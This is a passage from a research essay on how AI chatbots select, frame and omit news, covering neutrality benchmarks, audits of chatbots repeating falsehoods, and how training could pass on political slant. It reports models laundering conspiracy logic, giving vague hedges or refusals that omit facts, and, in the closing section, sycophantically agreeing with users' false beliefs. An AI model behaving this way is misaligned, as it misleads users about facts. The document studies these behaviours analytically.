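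The assistants didn't act consistently on these judgements. Seven of the ten advised caution about the news site Index.hu, but it was the tenth most-cited source in the study. If an assistant cites outlets it warns people about, it can't be choosing sources purely by the quality standards it describes.

Rating articles instead of outlets would remove some of the disagreement. In Iceland, the experts flagged the mainstream site Vísir eight times, and every page they called untrustworthy there was an opinion piece by a member of the public. A low score for the whole outlet would have penalised its newsroom for articles its reporters didn't write.

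## Framing and omission in answers on contested issues

An assistant can cite reliable outlets and still mislead its user by omitting relevant facts. For example, a Reuters article may report both a company's profits and its debts, but the assistant may mention only one of them.

Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them easier to notice and remember, so as to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. He held that what a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes, and illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average outcome. Only 22% of another group chose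 the same programme when told that 400 people would die.

### Two true answers about one vote

An answer frames an issue by which facts it includes, the order it puts them in, whose words it uses and what judgement it makes. The invented vote on taking Harwick's water company into public ownership illustrates these choices.

Suppose a region is voting on whether to buy a company that supplies 400,000 households and made a profit of £32 million last year. The region would borrow the £600 million price at 5% and pay £30 million a year in interest. If profits hold steady, it would gain £2 million a year, or £5 per household. A voter asks two assistants, "What would a yes vote mean for us?", and every sentence in both answers is true.

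| Choice | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The fine over the valve; a profit of £80 per household | A price of £1,500 per household; the company has since replaced the valve |
| Order | Opens with the fine | Opens with the price |
| Words | Supporters want to "take back our water" | Opponents call it a "state takeover" |
| Judgement | None stated, but the company sounds unfit | None stated, but the plan sounds unaffordable |

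The first answer leaves out the cost of buying the company, so a reader could expect to save £80 a year. The second leaves out the income from owning it, so a reader could expect to lose £1,500. Like the two accounts of the leak, both answers would pass a fact-check. They would also pass a test that looks only for stated opinions.

Some of the four choices matter more than others. Adding the missing figures would correct readers' beliefs about the money even if both slogans stayed, but replacing the slogans with "public ownership" would not. On abortion, where "unborn child" and "fetus" each suggest a position, the wording probably accounts for more of the effect on readers.

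Newspaper readers often know which way their paper leans and can allow for it. Voitl and Roth argue in *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (2026) that the framing in AI summaries is largely invisible to users. They cite a small study from January 2026 in which many people worried about political bias in traditional news but regarded chatbots as neutral.

### Accuracy, balance and neutrality

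Accuracy, balance and neutrality are different qualities, though people often treat them as one. An answer is accurate if its claims match the evidence, balanced if it gives each side similar space and care, and neutral if it doesn't push the reader further towards a side than the evidence justifies. Both Harwick answers are accurate, but neither is balanced or neutral.

Balance can make an answer less neutral when the evidence strongly favors one side. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, showed this in a sample of 636 articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation alone explains it, although climate scientists had largely settled on the first view. Another 35% mentioned both but stressed the human contribution.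 By following a professional rule about fairness, the reporters gave readers a false picture of the science. Maxwell Boykoff later found that American newspapers had mostly stopped giving the two views equal attention by 2006.

Quoting just one expert from each side can greatly distort how much experts agree. If 97 of 100 experts agree and a reporter picks two at random, the chance of getting one from each side is about 6%. A reporter who always quotes one from each side produces that unlikely result every time. Stating the numbers doesn't fully correct the distortion. In a 2016 study by the psychologist Derek Koehler, participants saw how many experts took each side, and some also read a comment from each. Those who read the comments were worse at telling near-agreement from real division.

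A single verdict on a question of values can mislead in much the same way. An assistant can report which countries allow assisted dying, what safeguards they use and how many people choose it, but these facts don't settle whether a dying person's right to choose outweighs the risk that others will feel pressured to do the same. If the assistant simply answers "yes, it should be legal", it presents one way of weighing those things as a finding and hides that well-informed people weigh them differently.

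Most disputes involve questions of both fact and value. Whether a yes vote would cut bills in Harwick has at least a rough factual answer, but whether anyone should profit from supplying water is a question of values. A good response would have to give a verdict on the first and set out the disagreement on the second, perhaps in the same paragraph.

### Turning editors' judgement into a test

In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) tried to build these distinctions into a benchmark. Forum AI, the company behind it, interviewed senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders about how they judge political information. The researchers turned the interviews into written standards for source quality, factuality and neutrality. Specialists then marked sample answers against these standards, and the researchers tuned AI judges until they gave marks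 similar to the specialists'.

Under the neutrality standard, the judge first classifies the question, for instance as factual, loaded, normative or a direct instruction, and then applies the rules for that type. If a user asks for the best case for public ownership, a one-sided answer is neutral because it does what the user asked. If the user asks "Why did the council let the company poison us?", the answer should correct the premise without going so far as to defend the company. An answer that fails goes to a second judge, which decides whether it leans left or right in American terms. Omissions, selective refusals and a heavier burden of proof for one side can count as signs of a lean.

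The experts agreed more about neutrality than about facts. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.72 for neutrality and 0.39 for whether a claim was true. Wilde and colleagues found that most of the factual disagreements were about how strictly to read a claim, such as one about what "most states" say. For neutrality, the flowchart had already settled many such questions. The high agreement therefore shows that the rules are clear but doesn't show that they are right. Wilde and colleagues accept that reasonable people could choose different rules, but they keep the full flowcharts private, so outsiders can't see exactly what the rules are.

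In May 2026 they put 3,135 questions to four models with web search available.

| Model | Neutral answers | Answers with no false claim | Source quality (0–100) | Lean among slanted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 81.5 | 12.7 to 1 left |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 78.8 | 4.9 to 1 left |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 74.3 | 15.5 to 1 left |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 73.7 | 4.2 to 1 right |

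The last column covers only answers that failed on neutrality and leaned clearly one way, so it can make slanted answers seem more common than they are. Claude failed on 17.8% of questions, so at a ratio of 12.7 to 1, at most about 16% of all its answers leaned left. The same calculation for Grok gives at most 24% leaning right. These shares are still substantial, and each of the four models leaned mostly in one direction when it failed.

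The factuality column is flawed because a model can improve its score by saying less. One false claim fails the whole answer, but the benchmark has no matching penalty for leaving out a relevant fact. Gemini and Grok made errors at similar rates, in 3.1% and 3.6% of their claims, but Grok made 19 claims per answer to Gemini's 11, and 43% of its answers contained an error, compared with 25% of Gemini's. GPT-5.5's lead is better explained by accuracy than by brevity, since it made nearly 14 claims per answer and got fewer than 1% of them wrong.

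Forum AI's results for elections alone were much worse. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or sources, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. If those figures cover the same answers, about 54% failed only on bias or sourcing. The overall failure rate therefore depends heavily on how strict the sourcing test is, because source quality is a matter of degree.

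### Right facts and wrong context

Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (August 2026) summarises three studies as showing that chatbots can get facts right while failing on context and judgement. The studies support that conclusion to different degrees.

The clearest support comes from a test by the Norwegian firms Factiverse and Revontulet, described in *Norway's deadliest terrorist attack, through the eyes of AI chatbots* (Vatndal, Setty and Jacob, 2026). The firms tested nine chatbots on the attacks of 22 July 2011, in which a far-right extremist killed 77 people. They wrote 104 prompts each in English and Norwegian, ranging from plain questions to ones with a false premise, and collected 5,616 responses. Accuracy varied by chatbot from 64% to 96%.

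Most models got the basic facts right and rejected the conspiracy theories. Several then restated the theories' logic in softer language, crediting "legitimate concerns" or "valid grievances". Vatndal and colleagues call this pattern "reject-then-launder". Grok, for example, wrote that "nationalist perspectives correctly identify selective application of collective blame". Models were much better at refusing a blunt request, such as one for a tribute to the attacker, than at detecting a conspiratorial assumption in an ordinary question. EU DisinfoLab, on a page for a webinar sponsored by Factiverse, points out that missing information can't be the cause of these failures. That seems right for an attack 15 years old, but it wouldn't hold for a developing story.

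A second study, *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), found fairly few replies that both challenged and endorsed a claim, even with users who invited them. It tested ten systems for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. Analysts posed as users who held antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant views, or were curious about them, and coded 1,800 replies. They coded 1,143 replies mainly as pushing back or offering counterarguments. In 84 of these, or about 7%, they also found uncritical validation of the user's claims.

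Dukić and colleagues also coded replies that set out counterarguments or several perspectives without taking a side. They called these "rebuttals" and ranked them below direct challenges. Among the nine mainstream systems, rebuttals made up 21% of replies on misogyny, 16% on migrants and 7% on antisemitism. The models may treat hostility to women as a more open question than hostility to Jews. Some of the gap could come from the prompts, since a complaint about dating leaves more to discuss than a claim about a secret world government.

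The third study fits Jordaan's heading badly because it measures factual failures. The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), from the ratings company NewsGuard, tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims about the news, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. That rate also depends on the choice of claims and the wording of the prompts, some of which are leading or written as a propagandist would write them. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, which NewsGuard had helped to write, and found that the chatbots did surprisingly well.

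### Refusals and hedges

Refusing to answer is the clearest form of omission because it leaves out everything. It can be the right choice when nobody knows the facts yet, as in the first hours of a breaking story.

NewsGuard's older audits show the trade-off. According to its figures in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), the leading chatbots declined 31% of prompts about false news claims in August 2024 and repeated the falsehood in 18%. A year later they declined none and repeated the falsehood in 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributed this doubling to companies making chatbots answer more prompts and search the web. But the share of prompts that chatbots answered without repeating the falsehood also rose, from 51% to 65%.

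Per 100 prompts, the chatbots went from 31 non-answers and 18 false answers to no non-answers and 35 false answers. Whether they improved depends on how much worse a false answer is than a non-answer. If it is w times as bad, the total harm went from 31 + 18w to 35w, so the chatbots got worse if w is above about 1.8. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) adds the two into a single "fail rate", which treats them as equally bad, and by that measure the chatbots improved.

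Refusals slant an assistant's answers when it declines one side's requests more often than the other's. A model that declines 9% of political requests may decline 9% from each side, or 18% from one side and none from the other. The overall rate is the same in both cases, which is why NewsBench tests for selective refusals.

A hedged answer leaves out less than a refusal, but it can still omit the information the user needed. When Vatndal and colleagues put a leading question about the Norwegian attacks to Meta's Llama, it replied that it was "essential to consider the context and implications of such a claim". It could have answered with a plain "no", as one of Anthropic's models did. In the study by Dukić and colleagues, the Llama model in Meta's own assistant changed the subject or stayed vague in 39 of 180 replies, more than it gave any other type of reply. A user who gets such a reply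 to a factual question may well conclude that the facts are in doubt.

### What developers measure

Companies write rules for how their models handle contested topics, and two companies have published tests of their models' behavior. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests that take opposing sides on the same topic, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for Republican healthcare policy. A pair counts as even-handed if the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

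Anthropic tested models for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The test also measured refusals and how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledges opposing views much more often than Opus 4.7, and that it tends to give over-elaborate refusals.

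The paired method is good at finding unequal effort, but it can't find an omission that both answers share. If an assistant wrote one essay for the Harwick purchase and one against, and neither mentioned the interest, the pair could get full marks. The method may also reward false balance, because a model that gives weaker evidence for one side loses marks even if the evidence for that side is weaker. Anthropic reduces this risk by choosing contested political topics, but many of those depend partly on facts.

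OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) asks models about 100 topics in five ways each, from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side where several are legitimate, and refusing without good reason. One-sided coverage, the fault closest to gatekeeping, was among the three most common. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors, and strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

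OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers, including those about recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. If 1% of answers concerned politics, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of those. In the NewsBench test, a later ChatGPT model failed on neutrality in 25% of answers. The two results can both be correct because the prompts, models and definitions differ. However, a reader who saw only the first result would form a very different opinion of ChatGPT from one who saw only the second. OpenAI's evaluation also excludes web search, so it doesn't cover answers in which an assistant selects from current news.

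### Who does the marking

Wilde and colleagues argue that companies are badly placed to evaluate their own models. They also have a political reason to publish good scores. Fortune (2025) describes a July 2025 executive order that bars US federal agencies from buying AI systems that put ideological agendas before accuracy. It also reports that the White House's AI adviser had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology.

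The published results don't look like crude cheating. Anthropic ranked two rivals' models above its own and released its prompts and grading instructions. When GPT-5 marked the same answers, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The comparison wasn't quite level, though, because the Claude models had a system prompt telling them to be even-handed and GPT-5 and Gemini did not.

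Two graders can agree and still miss the same omission. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, a manual check found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. Graders can also disagree. Factiverse had both Grok and an OpenAI model grade its 5,616 responses, and their results differed by as much as 17 percentage points, with Grok the more lenient. Models from both companies finished near the bottom, so favouritism towards the graders' own makers doesn't explain the ranking.

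A company chooses the definition of bias and then trains its models to satisfy it, which is a more serious problem than dishonesty. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude for traits such as answering without being identifiable as conservative or liberal. A high score on even-handedness shows that such training worked for the qualities the test measures, but it is weaker evidence about anything else, including whether answers omit facts.

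Outside auditors have commercial interests too, since Factiverse sells claim-detection software and NewsGuard sells ratings. The best protection is to publish enough for others to repeat the scoring. Anthropic's test is easier to check than NewsBench, whose flowcharts are private.

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, who also worked on NewsBench, asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models. On 18 of 30 political questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. They saw less slant when a model was asked for a neutral answer. Readers are good judges of whether wording sounds loaded, but they can't notice when an answer omits a fact they have never heard of.

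### Finding what is missing

To measure an omission, a researcher needs some idea of what the answer should have contained. Journalists can supply this from memory. For the EBU's *News integrity in AI assistants*, staff at 22 public broadcasters marked more than 3,000 answers, partly on whether each gave enough context. But each journalist has a slightly different idea of what an answer should include, and a low mark doesn't show which fact was missing.

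A written list solves that problem. Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau devised a way to make one in 2004, called the pyramid method, for testing automatic summaries. Several people summarise the same material, and each fact gets a weight equal to the number of people who included it. The score for a new summary is then:

pyramid score = (total weight of its facts) ÷ (highest total possible with that many facts)

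Suppose five journalists write short answers about the Harwick vote. All five include the price, four include the profit, four the interest, three the fine and two the new valve. Each slogan appears in only one answer. A fact is worth one point for each journalist who includes it. The first assistant's answer has the fine, the profit and a slogan, for a total of 8. The second has the price, the new valve and a slogan, which also makes 8. The highest possible total for three facts is 13, so both answers score 8/13, or about 0.62.

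Both answers get the same score for leaving out important facts, even though they mislead in opposite directions. The researcher therefore also has to record which side each missing fact would help. The first answer omits the price and the interest, which count against buying the company, while the second omits the profit and the fine, which count in favour. If the facts missing from a few hundred answers regularly favoured the same side, that would be good evidence of slant.

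The list depends on who writes it. Five journalists from similar papers may all leave out the same fact, and the method then counts that omission as correct. On a contested issue, the researcher could also have campaigners from each side write lists. If both sides considered a fact essential, an assistant's omission of it would be hard to justify.

Testing readers avoids the need for a full list. Researchers could ask people who had read an answer how much an average Harwick household would gain or lose each year from a yes vote. If readers of the first answer said it would gain £80 and readers of the second said it would lose £1,500, both answers would have failed, even if a fact-checker found every sentence accurate. Researchers would still have to choose the questions, and if they asked only about money, they wouldn't find out whether readers had heard of the fine.

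## Whether training reproduces the biases of human gatekeepers

If an assistant keeps leaving out the same kinds of facts, its training is an obvious place to look for the cause. One explanation is that assistants pick up the habits of newsrooms. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Newsrooms have known biases, such as favouring bad news and official sources.
2. Models learn from newsroom output during pretraining.
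3. Preference training rewards answers that people like, much as audience figures reward popular stories.
4. So assistants inherit newsroom biases from pretraining, or rebuild them in preference training.

A model could inherit human gatekeepers' biases from its pretraining text or develop similar ones through preference training, and either could happen without the other. Even if pretraining left no trace of newsroom habits, preference training might produce similar ones because the raters resemble newspaper readers. But biased text doesn't necessarily produce a biased assistant. The web contains a great deal of crime reporting, but also decades of complaints that newspapers print too much of it, and a model learns to predict both.

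The claim about newsrooms is the least controversial, though the evidence for it is patchy. Soroka's finding that coverage tilts towards bad news relies on official unemployment figures. Nobody has a similar count of everything that officials or elite countries did in a day, so a tilt towards them is harder to measure. Political bias is even more disputed. In the 2001 study of coverage of Congress, journalists' own politics didn't predict which bills got attention, so an assistant that leans left didn't necessarily copy that lean from newsrooms.

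### What pretraining passes on

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting its training text, whether or not that text is accurate. Suppose unemployment rises in half of all months, but 75% of the training sentences that begin "Unemployment last month" continue with "rose". A model that gives "rose" a probability of 75% has an average error, measured as −log p, of 0.56 on the next word. A model that gives it 50%, the true share of months, has an average error of 0.69. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards 75%, which reflects newsrooms' coverage rather than how often unemployment rose.

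However, an assistant rarely answers by continuing a newspaper's sentence, and it may have the official figures in its search results. To find out whether news in the training data affects answers, researchers have to change the data and see whether the answers change. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *State media control influences large language models*, a study of news that the Chinese state writes or selects.

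About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, shared long passages with state-coordinated news. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the news had reached the collection through copies elsewhere.

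The researchers then further pretrained Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model with little Chinese in its training data, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: articles scripted by the government, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar subjects and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web text. All three made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted articles answered no and referred to a "people's democracy".

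Comparing the three sets matters because ordinary Chinese text might also be more favorable to China than English text is. The scripted articles had a larger effect than either other Chinese writing or other news about the same events. So pretraining alone can transfer a slant in news coverage to a model, at least when the slanted text is concentrated and the model has been trained on little else in the language.

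Commercial models show a similar pattern, though nobody outside the companies can change their training data. Waight and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, and they replicated the result with newer models. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, models gave more favourable answers about governments with tighter control of the media when the questions were in the local language. State media may have even more influence in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that it makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

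Other causes could contribute to these differences. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models' assessments of political figures vary with the developer's region and the language of the question. But region also affects which data a developer collects and which laws it must follow, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the news.

State-scripted news is also unusually likely to pass its bias on to a model, because hundreds of papers print the same line. Independent newsrooms have different slants, some of which should cancel out in a large collection of text, but the habits they share, such as preferring bad news, would remain. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment for those habits, with one model trained on ordinary news and another on news that reports good and bad events in their true proportions.

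### Similar rankings of outlets

If pretraining also teaches models which outlets to favour, models trained on similar text should have similar favourites. Khan and colleagues found that whenever models had strong preferences between news outlets, their rankings were strongly correlated, even across companies. The researchers suggest that the cause may be the large collections of web text that the companies share.

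Khan and colleagues tested one simple version of this idea, that a model might favour an outlet because its name often appears near the phrase "journalistic standards", the quality on which the models had to judge the stories. They counted such appearances in ten widely used collections of pretraining text, but the counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News appeared near the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared near it less often and ranked high.

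Although the number of mentions predicts nothing, a model could still have learned outlets' reputations from what people wrote about them. The count treats praise and criticism alike. An article accusing Fox News of abandoning journalistic standards adds one to its total, as does one praising it for upholding them. Scoring each mention as favourable or unfavourable would be a fairer test.

Pretraining can't be the whole explanation either. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same pretrained base, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta had trained one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek had trained the other on reasoning text from its R1 model. The two had markedly different source preferences. One pair of models is weak evidence, however, and a study that Khan and colleagues cite concluded that models' cognitive biases, such as errors in weighing risks, come mostly from pretraining. The two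 findings could both be true if a model learns each outlet's reputation in pretraining and later training determines how much it acts on that reputation.

### How training can create a favourite

The later training takes several forms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses raters' choices without a separate scoring model. The developers keep a copy of the model from before the training, and an answer's score depends on how much more likely the answer has become since then:

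score = β × log(probability now ÷ probability before)

Training adjusts the model until these scores predict the raters' choices, using the same formula as a separate scoring model. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, then with β set to 0.1, the predicted chance that a rater would choose the preferred answer is only 53%. Since the rater did choose it, training pushes the two probabilities further apart. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to predict the choice, so the model stays closer to where it started.

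The formula does not include the rater's reason for choosing an answer. If the preferred answer is clearer, longer and cites Reuters, training may strengthen all three features. Training can separate the effect of clarity from that of citing Reuters only if other pairs include clear answers that cite a different source.

Song and colleagues used this property to create new source preferences. They took pairs of products that a web search had returned for the same request, such as a shirt of a certain colour and price. One product in each pair met exactly one more requirement than the other, and only this made it the right choice. The researchers then replaced the real shops' names with invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis, so that no model could already prefer one shop to another.

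Song and colleagues made three versions of a training set of 5,000 pairs of products. The products and the right answers were the same in each, but the better product carried the name of one invented shop, the target, in 80%, 50% or 20% of pairs, depending on the version. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a product's position did not indicate whether it was the better one. They trained three small models on each version with DPO, then tested them on new requests in which the two products met exactly the same requirements and each product appeared under both shop names.

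| Training pairs in which the target shop had the better product | Target shop chosen between equal products |
|---|---|
| No training yet | About 50% |
| 80% | 70% to 75% |
| 50% | 49% to 51% |
| 20% | 24% to 29% |

The 80% version made all three models favour a shop that offered no advantage in the test. No rater had liked the shop or even considered it. Its name had been a useful clue during training, and the models kept using it after it stopped helping. The same could happen with news. If agency reports are better than local ones in most training pairs, perfectly fair raters could still produce an assistant that picks Reuters over an equally good report from Harwick's local paper.

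The same method could change preferences that models already had. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of pairs where the products were equal. After training on data in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it in 50% to 52% of such pairs. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, that fell to 18% to 25%. A developer who knows which outlets tend to accompany the preferred answers could therefore correct a preference by rebalancing the data.

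It's less clear that real preferences arose in this way. Song and colleagues found that models tended to prefer sites whose results met more of the users' requirements on average, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.78 for the 20 most common sites in each area. That fits the explanation, but they point out that it doesn't show what was in the models' training data. The experiment also focused unusually heavily on choosing sources. Every training example was a choice between two labelled sources, whereas most ordinary preference data concerns recipes, code and other requests in which no outlet appears.

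### Votes and clicks

Yang's Search Arena data include users' votes between pairs of answers, which give some idea of whether people reward particular outlets. About half of the conversations had a rating. Yang kept those in which the user picked a winner and each answer cited at least one news source, which left 1,534 comparisons. Yang then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of an answer affected its chance of winning.

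Longer answers were more likely to win users' votes. The share of citations going to news outlets made no significant difference, and neither did the outlets' political slant or quality.

The finding about slant is weaker than the finding about length. Only about 1% of the news citations in Yang's data went to right-leaning outlets, so voters had few chances to choose between answers that cited them and answers that didn't. Yang also adjusted for length, which is right for learning what people care about, but training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes no such adjustment. Long answers win more often, so if they also tend to cite the *New York Times*, the model may learn to favour that newspaper even if no voter looked at the source.

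So Yang's and Song's results are compatible, because raters who ignore sources can still teach an assistant to prefer a source that often appears in the answers they choose. Yang's data do count against the simpler explanation that users vote for outlets they like and the assistant learns their politics.

Votes also differ from the figures newsrooms use. In *The News Gap* (2013), Pablo Boczkowski and Eugenia Mitchelstein compared the stories editors displayed most prominently with those readers clicked on most, across 20 news sites in seven countries. Editors favoured politics, economics and foreign affairs, while readers preferred sport, crime and entertainment. Clicks can influence where editors place stories. Angela Lee, Seth Lewis and Matthew Powers found in 2014 that editors at three American newspaper sites later gave better positions to stories that had drawn clicks.

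Readers also click more on negative headlines. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed experiments in which the site Upworthy showed different readers different headlines for the same story. They report that each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%.

Evidence about clicks can't simply be treated as evidence about votes. Readers click before they have seen the story, so clicks measure how attractive the headline is. Search Arena users vote after reading both answers, and an alarming opening may not help an answer that turns out to have little substance. This is a guess, because Yang didn't test whether negative answers won more votes.

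Editors can also ignore their audience figures. Angèle Christin's *Metrics at Work* (2020), a study of web newsrooms in New York and Paris, found that journalists responded quite differently to similar traffic data. A model in training can't disregard preferences this way, since every recorded preference adjusts it directly. Preference training could therefore reproduce raters' tastes more faithfully than a newsroom reproduces its readers' tastes.

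The clearest of these tastes is for length. Mr. Gates was under nearly the opposite pressure, and threw stories away for lack of space. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that raters disproportionately choose longer answers, and that models trained on those choices write longer answers. This isn't all bad for gatekeeping, since a longer answer about the Harwick leak has room for the fine and the late siren, but it could also fill the space with background that every article repeats.

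### Political slant in data and reward models

Several studies have looked for a political slant at each stage of training. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled documents from six datasets used to train three families of open models. Most documents had no political leaning, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by at least 1.7 to 1. The ratio was highest in data used later in training, at 6.3 to 1 in a set of example conversations and 4.5 to 1 in a set of preference pairs.

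The models' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, correlated strongly (0.88) with those of the documents in the data. Most models already had these stances before any preference training. In contrast, Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that models leaned further right after pretraining and moved left later, though they studied older models.

The correlation doesn't establish that the documents caused the stances. The pretraining datasets took similar positions on the eight issues, so there was no right-leaning dataset for comparison. Language models also classified the documents, and they could share the slant they were measuring. Ceron and colleagues checked them against human labels and found that they missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. The datasets also include blogs, forums and other text,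 so even proof that the documents caused the stances wouldn't show that the bias came from newsrooms.

Reward models, which score answers in the older form of preference training, are easier to test than assistants because their output is a number. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues used three open reward models to score 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The researchers then removed political examples from the training data and trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. These models scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 cases.

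One interpretation is that raters and fact collections lean left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) proposes instead that the goals of training, such as avoiding harm, already overlap with left-leaning principles. If so, an assistant could lean left without learning anything from journalists. However, Fulay found that both kinds of reward model preferred the right-leaning statements on taxes. A general principle about harm doesn't obviously explain why a model would favour the left on climate and the right on tax.

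Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The models' scores best matched the answers of people from the South who had less formal education, and were a worse match for people at the political extremes, which is hard to reconcile with a simple left slant. Both Elle's study and Fulay's included UltraRM and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, so the choice of models can't fully explain why the results differ. Fulay and colleagues recorded which of two statements scored higher, while Elle compared the whole spread of scores with the spread of opinion in each group. On Elle's measure, a reward model that gives all the options similar scores will look most like a group whose members disagree, whatever their politics.

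Preference training also can't erase the effects of pretraining, because developers usually build the reward model, which scores the answers, from a pretrained model too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) covers ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. For one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one to versions of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference between the two families proved surprisingly durable.

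None of these studies had models choose facts. A reward model that scores "taxes should fall" above "taxes should rise" might still give its highest score to an answer that includes the drawbacks of both. Developers can also train against a slant in the preference data, as Anthropic does when it rewards even-handed answers, so the slant needn't reach the finished product.

### Agreeing with the user

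Newspapers slant their coverage towards their readers' politics. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that the politics of a newspaper's potential readers explained much more of its slant than the identity of its owner. A newspaper can please only the average reader because it prints one edition for everyone in its market, while an assistant can agree with each user separately.

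Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's belief, even a false one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when preference training makes it worse. In their idealised version of training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(strength × score), where the strength is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. If agreeing scores one point higher and the strength is 1, the weights become 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 for agreeing and 0.8 for correcting, so the model now agrees 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.8), or about 40%, of the time.

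By the same calculation, the pressure does little harm when the model rarely agreed to begin with. A model that agreed 1% of the time would now agree about 3% of the time. Agreement grows most where the model was already unsure, which is more likely with an obscure local dispute than with the boiling point of water.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they produced 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions.

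They also tested whether the scores change behaviour by having a model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers produced more agreement on questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less on the others. The model also agreed with mistaken users more after full preference training than before it. Other kinds of training may have the same effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a study in which training on warm, friendly conversations was enough to make five models affirm users' false beliefs about 40% more.

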